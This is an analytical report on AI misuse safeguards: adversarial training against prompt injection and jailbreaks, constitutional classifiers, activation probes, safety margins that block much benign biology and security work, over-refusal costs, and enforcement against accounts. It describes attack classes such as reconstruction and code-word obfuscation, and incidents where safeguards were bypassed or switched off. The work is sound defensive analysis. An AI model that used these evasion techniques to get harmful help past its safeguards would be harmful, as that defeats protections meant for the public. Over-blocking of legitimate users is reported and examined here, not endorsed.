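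A smaller part of the training covered jailbreaks, with GPT-Red playing a user who steered a conversation towards forbidden help. A grader scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red was trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. GPT-Red earned no reward for a message that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer. It also earned none for a message that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. The plausibility rule kept the training realistic, but it probably meant that defenders saw few of the stranger inputs that real attackers try.

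OpenAI then used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). In a replica of a public competition, GPT-Red found working injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In the same exercise, less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

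These gains don't seem to have carried over to abuse by users. GPT-5.6 Sol had this training but scored 5.8% on OpenAI's adversarial biology prompts. Even allowing for how OpenAI built that test, the score would be hard to explain if learning to resist prompt injections also taught a model to resist jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, on multi-turn attacks and on images.

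For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added what it calls new robustness training techniques, and refusals on the same biology prompts rose to 97.3%. OpenAI hasn't explained the techniques in detail, but it says its biology training uses examples based on threat scenarios, and its cyber training includes simulated tasks, built from real usage, in which the model has to both answer and act safely.

### Has the model learned, or only memorised?

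If an attacking model favours one disguise, such as presenting every request as fiction, the defending model can learn to refuse requests presented that way without getting any better at recognising dangerous ones. It will then do very well in a test written by the same attacker and fail when somebody uses another disguise. To detect this problem, developers need a held-out attacker, meaning a source of attacks that played no part in the training.

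This test has weaker and stronger versions. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the less effective half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the more effective half. That shows whether the model can resist harder attacks, but only from the same attacker. They also held out some datasets and one type of work, coding tasks in which the model uses tools. Across these tests, the model's success rate rose above 50%, reaching 89% at best. The model had clearly learned something general, though many of the unfamiliar attacks still worked. When they reran the human-written attacks from the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success.

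For Astra, OpenAI went further and had a held-out attacker write half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests. The published scores combine the two halves, but they still set a minimum for the held-out result. Even if Astra had refused every high-risk biology prompt from the familiar attacker, it would need to have refused at least 94.6% of the unfamiliar ones to reach its overall score of 97.3%. The same calculation gives at least 83% for cyber prompts, where the overall score is 91.5%. Memorised attacks can't account for scores that high. The strength of this evidence depends on how different the held-out attacker was from the familiar one, which OpenAI doesn't report for these fixed tests.

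The training may only move the weakness somewhere else, and some of OpenAI's own results point that way. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, the attacker repeatedly found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Later versions of the attacker were better at breaking almost every version of the defender. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

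After the training, OpenAI's models do much better even against attackers they didn't face in training. This suggests that the training leaves fewer weaknesses and makes them harder to find, rather than just moving them. But some weaknesses remain. Before OpenAI released Astra, its automated searches still found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, though the searches had access to internal information that ordinary users don't see.

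### The price in refused biology questions

A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI therefore tests its models on three kinds of biology request, with outside monitors switched off. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Type of request | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe answer | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
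| Dual-use | Safe answer | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | No over-refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 57 in 1,000 to 2, and unsafe answers to dual-use requests fell from 89 to 30. Refusals of benign requests doubled from 11 in 1,000 to 22, which OpenAI calls a slight regression.

Whether the increase in refusals of harmless requests is slight depends on how many requests of each kind arrive. If 1,000 of a million biology requests were severe and the rest benign, then at these rates Astra would give 55 fewer unsafe answers than Sol and refuse about 11,000 more harmless requests, or 200 for each unsafe answer it prevents. The real numbers will be different. OpenAI doesn't publish the mix of requests, and the test includes red-teaming and synthetic prompts as well as ordinary traffic. The extra refusals are worth it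 if one of those 55 answers would have helped somebody make a pathogen, but not if the same information was in a textbook.

However, Astra beats GPT-5.5 on all three rows of the table, so better training can improve safety and usefulness together. Sol had changed in the opposite direction from Astra, becoming much more willing to answer benign questions and slightly less safe. OpenAI can also limit refusals of benign requests by saving its strictest refusals for accounts it considers risky. The table gives no margins of error, so the small change in benign refusals could partly be chance, but an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a change in the same direction. Astra with its safeguards running refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%.

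### Training for images

Researchers can use Mądry's objective almost unchanged to train models against small changes to pixels. Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA, replacing labels with captions and answers to questions. The table shows how some of their models performed on clean images and under their strongest attack. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and higher scores are better.

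| Model | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked (CIDEr) | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary encoder, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| Encoder hardened afterwards (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder hardened from the start | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Encoder hardened from the start, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

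Adversarial training on top of an ordinary encoder made the model worse at everything. Malik and colleagues think the encoder's output under attack was too unreliable for the rest of the model to learn from. The best results came from an encoder whose original training on pictures and captions from the web included altered images throughout. With it, the fully trained model lost about five percentage points of accuracy on clean questions and gained 30 under attack. The loss can be larger for particular skills. On questions that require reading text in a picture, accuracy was 42.9% with the ordinary encoder, 39.0% with the one trained on altered images from the start, and 31.0% with FARE.

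The hardened models also produced much less toxic text when attackers paired altered images with harmful prompts, although nobody had trained them against jailbreaks. That result is encouraging, but a hardened encoder resists only hidden changes to pixels. If a user photographs a forbidden question written on paper, the encoder should read it correctly, and the language model has to refuse. Encoders hardened this way are so far known only from research models.

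To train multimodal models to refuse harmful questions presented as photographs, developers add harmful requests with pictures to the post-training examples. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that teaching a language model to use images can undo some of its text-based refusal training. Fine-tuning small open models on a set of image requests built for this purpose restored the refusals with little effect on helpfulness.

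OpenAI has built a version of GPT-Red's training for images. The attacker uses an image generator to produce, for example, a doctored receipt or a web advertisement containing hidden instructions, and the defender has to ignore those instructions. This is also training against prompt injection, and it doesn't show how well a deployed model refuses when the user supplies a harmful picture.

### Removing the knowledge, or blocking its use

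All of these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead remove it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models lacked the knowledge and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in, even with 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look up what the filtering had removed.

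Filtering training data matters most for models with published weights, because a determined user can probably remove any other safeguard. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, using filters first built for GPT-4o. OpenAI's description of Astra's training data mentions filtering for personal information but not for biology.

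Another approach changes the model's internal representations. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that the activations that normally lead to a harmful answer lead to nonsense instead. In principle, this defence should work however the attacker phrases the request, because it depends on what the model is about to produce. But it was one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and their tailored attacks defeated it too. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's activations, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged.

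## What do classifiers around the model add, and what do they cost?

A classifier can block a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has gotten the model to write it. Because the classifier is separate from the model, the developer can retrain it when a new attack appears or a policy changes. But the developer has to pay to run the classifier on an enormous amount of harmless traffic, and it wrongly blocks some legitimate answers. Anthropic has published figures on both the protection and these drawbacks for two versions of the same design.

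### From a written list to a filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic started with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. For example, the list permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. With Claude's help, Anthropic turned the list into a large set of invented requests and answers covering every permitted and forbidden class. It varied them by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also added harmless queries from a contractor so that the classifiers would learn not to block such requests.

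Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier checks the user's request, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Either one can block the exchange.

Invented examples make up for a shortage of real ones, because few users ask for help with chemical weapons, and those who do won't cover every possible phrasing. They also make the classifiers easier to update, since Anthropic can change the list, generate new examples and retrain. But the classifiers mostly learn to recognize the disguises Anthropic thought to include.

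### Two attempts to break the first version

Anthropic first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic could not have put it in a product.

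A revised version reduced both problems. This version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 synthetic prompts. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a classifier-guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. 339 people got the model to answer the first question, but only four got it to answer the eighth, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had nearly found one.

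Anthropic points out that the demo was easier to beat than a real product would be. An automated grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it would investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. These are fair points, but a determined group could also spend much longer than a week trying to get past the classifiers.

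### Judging an answer together with its question

Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that the first version handled badly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both and presents the second version. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by using code words.

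Obfuscation works because the output classifier reads the answer without the question. Suppose a reader gets the publisher's assistant to refer to the murderer by the name of a flower. "It was the tulip" then reveals the murderer to anyone who has read the whole conversation, but an output classifier that sees only that sentence has no basis for blocking it.

Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Under two attacks that used disguises, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. An abuser who gets past the classifiers may therefore get bad advice. But some disguises seem to lower accuracy much less than others, and attackers can keep looking for better ones.

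Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, using the conversation so far as context each time. This also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the scattered pieces often become recognisable once the model starts putting them together.

To compare the designs, the team paid people to attack them using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Against the first version, attackers found four techniques that got answers to all eight questions, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Against the exchange classifier they found one, which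 took 100 hours. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run because it used a larger model to read the answers.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best available classifier on all of them wastes money. A cascade uses a cheap classifier to screen every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier.

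The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the first stage costs 1% as much as running the model and passes 5% of traffic to a second stage that costs 50% as much. The average cost is

1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5%

which compares with 50% if the second stage read everything. The saving slightly reduces detection. If the first stage passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches

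98% × 95% ≈ 93%

The second stage can't catch anything the first has let through, so developers set the first stage to flag even weak signs of abuse. This is practical because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing power but doesn't block the user.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage was about a third the size of the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage used about 0.33 units and the second only 0.10, so screening made up about 77% of the total compute. To save much more, the team needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

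### Reading the model's activations

An activation probe comes close to costing nothing because it reuses numbers that the model has already calculated. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A high z means the exchange looks harmful. The team estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

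The formula is simple, but training the probe is harder because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to flag harmful exchanges as the model is still writing. A harmful answer may start with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to flag those would also flag many harmless answers with similar openings.

The solution has two parts. First, the team averages z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. Second, it weights the training penalty at each token t by

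exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that token, the sum runs over all the scored tokens s in the exchange, and τ (tau) controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In a harmful exchange, most of the weight goes to the passages that already look most harmful, and the innocent opening hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight goes to any confident false alarm, so the probe learns to avoid those.

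On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. That is plausible, but people made a similar argument for circuit breakers, and tailored attacks defeated those. Because the 7,000 exchanges were a fixed set, the team had to let people attack the finished system to learn how the probe holds up against someone who adapts to it.

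### The second version under attack

In the finished system, a probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines both scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no technique that got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

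The table compares the four designs. Compute is relative to the team's own build of the first version, and the last column gives the share of real users' queries that each system refused.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
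| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The finished system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are too small to rank the designs with much confidence. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce three or four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about one time in nine. The three newer designs together had eight in about 993,000 queries, less than half the first version's rate. This is stronger evidence that the newer designs improved on the first version, but it doesn't show which of them is safest. The team also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two designs.

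A system with "no universal jailbreak" can also still be vulnerable on most questions. The one serious attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions but not all of them, which means six or seven, and an attacker might not need the rest. Expert testers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no such finding for the finished system. They also found that software bugs around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

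The reduction in computing power is much clearer. The finished system needs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the computing power required.

### How many innocent users get blocked?

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. The system recorded what it would have refused, without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which would have refused less than 1% of it.

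Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, which probably overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was a statistically insignificant increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The team's own build of the first version refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The finished system also refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage cascade without a probe, so adding the probe mainly saved money.

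Even 0.05% can produce far more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one exchange in a million is harmful and that the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others. Among a million exchanges, it will wrongly block

1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500

and correctly block one at most. That is about 500 false blocks for each true one, even though the classifier is right about 99.95% of harmless exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful instead, the ratio would be only about five to one.

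Irritating five hundred users may be acceptable if it stops one person from making a pathogen. But a developer shouldn't treat a single block as evidence that a user is dangerous, because if it banned all users on their first block, nearly all of those banned would be innocent.

The average also doesn't show which users get blocked. If questions about chemistry and biology made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the false blocks, the classifier would wrongly block 5% of them. A chemistry teacher might then be blocked every week, though most users would never notice the classifier.

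### How OpenAI's monitor differs

OpenAI's two-stage check for GPT-6 Astra is also a cascade, but its first stage detects only whether a conversation involves a guarded subject, while Anthropic's probe detects signs of harm. OpenAI's first stage consists of several topical classifiers. Some read Astra's activations, and others are updated versions of classifiers OpenAI used for earlier models. If any of them flags a conversation, it goes to the second stage.

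Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intent, and making a question about toxins sound like legitimate research doesn't change its subject. To avoid the second stage, an attacker would have to hide the subject from every topical classifier. The disadvantage is that harmless biology homework also goes to the second stage, so the system probably uses more compute on checking than one that looks for harm from the start.

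The second stage, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, is stricter than the model on both cybersecurity and laboratory work. It can block AI agents from running large-scale searches for software flaws, unless the user belongs to a programme for verified professionals.

GPT-5.6 was the first OpenAI model with activation classifiers that can pause an answer. Pausing makes a false alarm less disruptive. If the separate check finds nothing harmful, the user gets the rest of the answer after a short wait instead of losing it, as they would if the system blocked on the first alarm. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because the same content produces different activations in different models.

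OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had flagged, and invented examples. Such a test can help find weak spots, but it can't show how often the monitor interrupts ordinary users. OpenAI's description of the design doesn't give its running cost, so the efficiency of the two companies' systems can't be compared. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, which can include long-running tasks and work that doesn't seem to involve cybersecurity.

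### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made its classifiers block a wide range of requests that were probably harmless, accepting many more false blocks in return for more protection. The company believed that the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity could do serious damage, and its classifiers weren't yet precise enough to separate harmful requests from similar legitimate ones.

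Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band the safety margin. A publisher could add one to its reading assistant by blocking questions about the suspects' alibis as well as questions about who did it. Most readers blocked for asking about an alibi wouldn't be trying to learn the ending, but the assistant would be less likely to miss a cleverly worded question that gives it away. The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because a reader who gets slightly past the filter learns an alibi but not the murderer's identity. Anthropic said in June that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had been minor in this way.

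For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a margin |
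| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The second class includes the everyday work of security professionals. When Fable 5 refuses to help a company test its own network, the classifier has worked as intended, so Anthropic wouldn't count this as a false positive, even though the customer doesn't get help. The false-positive rate can therefore be low even when the model is much less useful to legitimate users whose whole line of work the developer has decided to block.

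In biology, Anthropic went further and blocked almost every query at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers improved the classifier. Launching with the block seems reasonable for the many users who never ask about biology, and biologists could still use the older models.

### Falling back to a weaker model

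When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the product usually sends it to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing, and shows the user a notice naming the model that answered. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

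Falling back to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to tolerate. Someone who asks Fable 5 about a blood test and gets a response from Opus loses some quality but still has an answer. For this to work, the weaker model must be good enough to satisfy most users and safe enough to receive the most suspicious requests. Opus therefore has its own safeguards, which can block the request a second time.

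Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share must have been much higher among people who work in biology or security. The 5% figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many queries and the two systems guard against different things.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes some less obvious drawbacks of the classifiers. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger a block with text he never typed. After a switch to Opus, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back, and the old request may then trigger another switch. Programmers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked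 request stops.

If a biology classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 has written anything, Anthropic still charges the user for it, and the answer from Opus costs extra. Anthropic says the charge discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards and applies only where false positives are rarest. It probably makes repeated attempts a little more expensive, but innocent users who get blocked pay it too.

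Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cyber safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for a few weeks. Anthropic then added a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

In August, Anthropic worked with outside experts to rewrite the biology classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. This should help people who want to understand their symptoms or study for an exam. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

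The 85% figure also doesn't show how much harmful use the new classifier still catches. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rates from before and after the change. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from making the classifier more precise and how much from making it more lenient.

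Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model is more capable. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar two-stage design for Opus 5, in which a probe checks every request and a second model judges the ones it flags.

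### What the classifiers receive from images, audio and video

Claude answers only in text, so a classifier can check its answers even when the question is a photograph. But if the classifier doesn't also receive the photograph, a harmful answer that makes sense only alongside it could look harmless. Anthropic built the exchange classifier to fix this weakness of judging answers without their questions.

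Anthropic and OpenAI say very little about how their classifiers handle images, audio or video. Cunningham and colleagues don't mention them. They describe exchanges as sequences of tokens, and they don't say whether the people who spent 1,736 hours attacking the system could send it pictures. They built the second-stage classifier from Haiku 4.5, which can read images, so Anthropic could show it a user's photograph, but the paper doesn't say whether Anthropic does.

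Anthropic comes closest to saying whether its classifiers check images. Its help page for Fable 5 says that the checks review everything the model reads, which, taken literally, includes images. But the page's examples are memory, connected services, search results and files, and it doesn't specify whether the classifier examines the image itself or only text taken from it. OpenAI says that its two-stage monitor scans the messages in all conversations, but its description of the monitor doesn't name any type of input.

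Activation probes might have an advantage here, because the layers they read process pictures as well as words. But a probe detects a harmful picture only if the picture produces activations like those in the probe's training examples, so a probe trained mostly on text could miss it. A developer could test this by sending the same forbidden questions as typed text, photographs and recordings, and comparing how often the probe flags each format. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor OpenAI's description of its monitor reports such a test.

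## What limits an abuser whose request gets through?

A user whose request is refused or blocked can try again a minute later. If an attempt gets past the model and its classifiers, what the abuser can do next depends on how soon the developer fixes the weakness and on measures aimed at the user, such as reviews of past conversations, account restrictions and bans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assumes, as OpenAI does, that a non-expert making a biological weapon would need repeated help, probably dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, the developer has many chances to notice the abuser.

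### From blocked requests to risky accounts

A single block is weak evidence of abuse, because most blocks fall on innocent people, but several blocks are stronger evidence. Suppose that a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges and that these errors are independent. A user who has 100 harmless exchanges then has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being blocked three or more times, while an abuser who is blocked one time in five will almost certainly be blocked that often over the same number of exchanges.

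But a chemistry teacher whose questions are falsely blocked 5% of the time has an 88% chance of reaching three blocks as well. Counting blocks separates abusers from most users, but not from professionals who work on the same subjects.

OpenAI therefore looks at what an account is trying to do over time. It may act against dual-use activity if the user shows malicious intent or keeps moving towards something harmful. Signs include repeated attempts to chain exploits (combine attacks on several software flaws) in cybersecurity, or to get practical help that the rules forbid in biology. OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds or the number of accounts that cross them, and it concedes that enforcement against whole accounts is "a coarse tool".

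Business customers complicate this, since one account may send requests from thousands of people using the customer's app. OpenAI lets these customers attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can act against one end user without affecting the others. The identifier is optional, and it helps only if the customer assigns it honestly.

Developers can also run classifiers on stored conversations to find abuse that they missed at the time. These offline classifiers can be slower and more thorough than the ones that run while a user waits. Anthropic planned in 2025 to use them to find jailbreaks, but by February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this work for chemical and biological weapons because the results weren't actionable enough. OpenAI still counts offline detection among its safeguards. Neither company reports how much abuse it finds this way, so it is hard to tell whether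 Anthropic lost anything valuable by lowering the priority.

### A stricter Astra for risky accounts

OpenAI can restrict accounts without banning them by applying stricter refusals that it trained into GPT-6 Astra. The model then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally allow. OpenAI also lets its monitors consider more context for these accounts, which should help them recognise a harmful task spread over several conversations.

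The biology version gives safe completions to a wider range of dual-use questions, and it scored 0.977 for safety in OpenAI's tests. The ordinary model scored 0.970 on dual-use requests, but the two scores probably aren't comparable, because the biology version has to withhold more. OpenAI gives no over-refusal rate for the biology version.

OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it judges to be higher-risk, but it doesn't explain how much evidence this takes. The evidence can reasonably be weaker than for a ban, because a misjudged researcher can still use the product. Stricter refusals may also delay an abuser for longer than a ban would, since a banned abuser knows at once that he needs another account.

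### A more permissive Astra for verified users

Trusted access programmes relax some of these limits for vetted users. OpenAI's biology programme gives organisations some dual-use help that the public product blocks, provided they show who they are and what the work is for. Its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also accepts individuals who verify their identity. Neither programme removes monitoring or permits the most dangerous kinds of help.

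Daybreak Blue, a level of access within the cybersecurity programme, shows how much difference verification makes. One of its uses is writing proof-of-concept exploits, code that demonstrates that a flaw can be attacked. Defenders use them to decide which flaws to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate for red-teaming tasks, in which a defender attacks a system with its owner's permission, rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. For finding, analysing and patching flaws, the rate reached 100%.

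OpenAI also tested Astra, with Daybreak Blue on, on a separate set of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, and the model fully completed only 3.5% of them. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the programme allows defensive work without allowing everything else. The result supports that claim, but it counts only full completions, and part of an answer might be enough for an attacker.

Anthropic also exempts some customers from its classifiers. In February it described exemptions for a life sciences company (up to 10,000), a few hundred other users, and a government product that runs on classified networks. Since November 2025 it has granted exemptions at large organisations to named employees who need them, rather than to the whole organisation. It also keeps a separate model for invited users, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer blocking classifiers, according to the blog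 post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### The value of a stolen account

A proof-of-concept exploit is useful to attackers for the same reason it is useful to defenders. Judging by OpenAI's completion rates, someone who took over a Daybreak Blue account would get help with these tasks about 38 times as often as an ordinary user. OpenAI includes hijacked trusted accounts in its threat model and gives members only standard access until they turn on extra account security. It is also restricting access for high-risk organisations and countries.

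Anthropic considered the same danger in its February report. An attacker might pass the vetting or steal a trusted customer's API key, the code that lets software use the model on the customer's account. Anthropic pays outside firms to search criminal forums for leaked keys, especially those belonging to exempt organisations. It judged this route "unlikely, though not implausible".

Later events make it look more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal trade in stolen keys. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political organisations, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and makes the activity appear to come from a legitimate customer. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies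 in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

The thieves in these cases took keys from Anthropic's customers, but some of the company's own contractors also had unchecked access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had this access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. When Anthropic described its exempt users in February, it didn't mention any of these people.

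Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high-risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 from neither source, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is only partly reassuring, because staff read very little of the traffic themselves, and Anthropic admits that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

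In a second incident, The Next Web reports, a few contractors obtained an API key that gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without its biology classifiers. The model was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the incident only because an outsider tipped it off, then contained it within 90 minutes and closed the access path the same day.

### How a reported jailbreak gets fixed

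Developers learn about jailbreaks from their own searches, from hired testers and from the public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists bounty programmes and a public form for reporting security flaws. In the biology programme, approved participants try to get answers to eight harmful questions from a copy of the model that Anthropic can monitor. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025.

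The developer first has to reproduce the attack, which is why OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit the whole exchange. The developer can then train an existing classifier on the attack and variations of it, or build a new classifier for that technique, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic can also train on bounty participants' attempts, including the failed ones. It generally runs another bounty against the new version before deploying a major change to its classifiers. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models to check that earlier fixes still hold, and found no material regressions with Astra.

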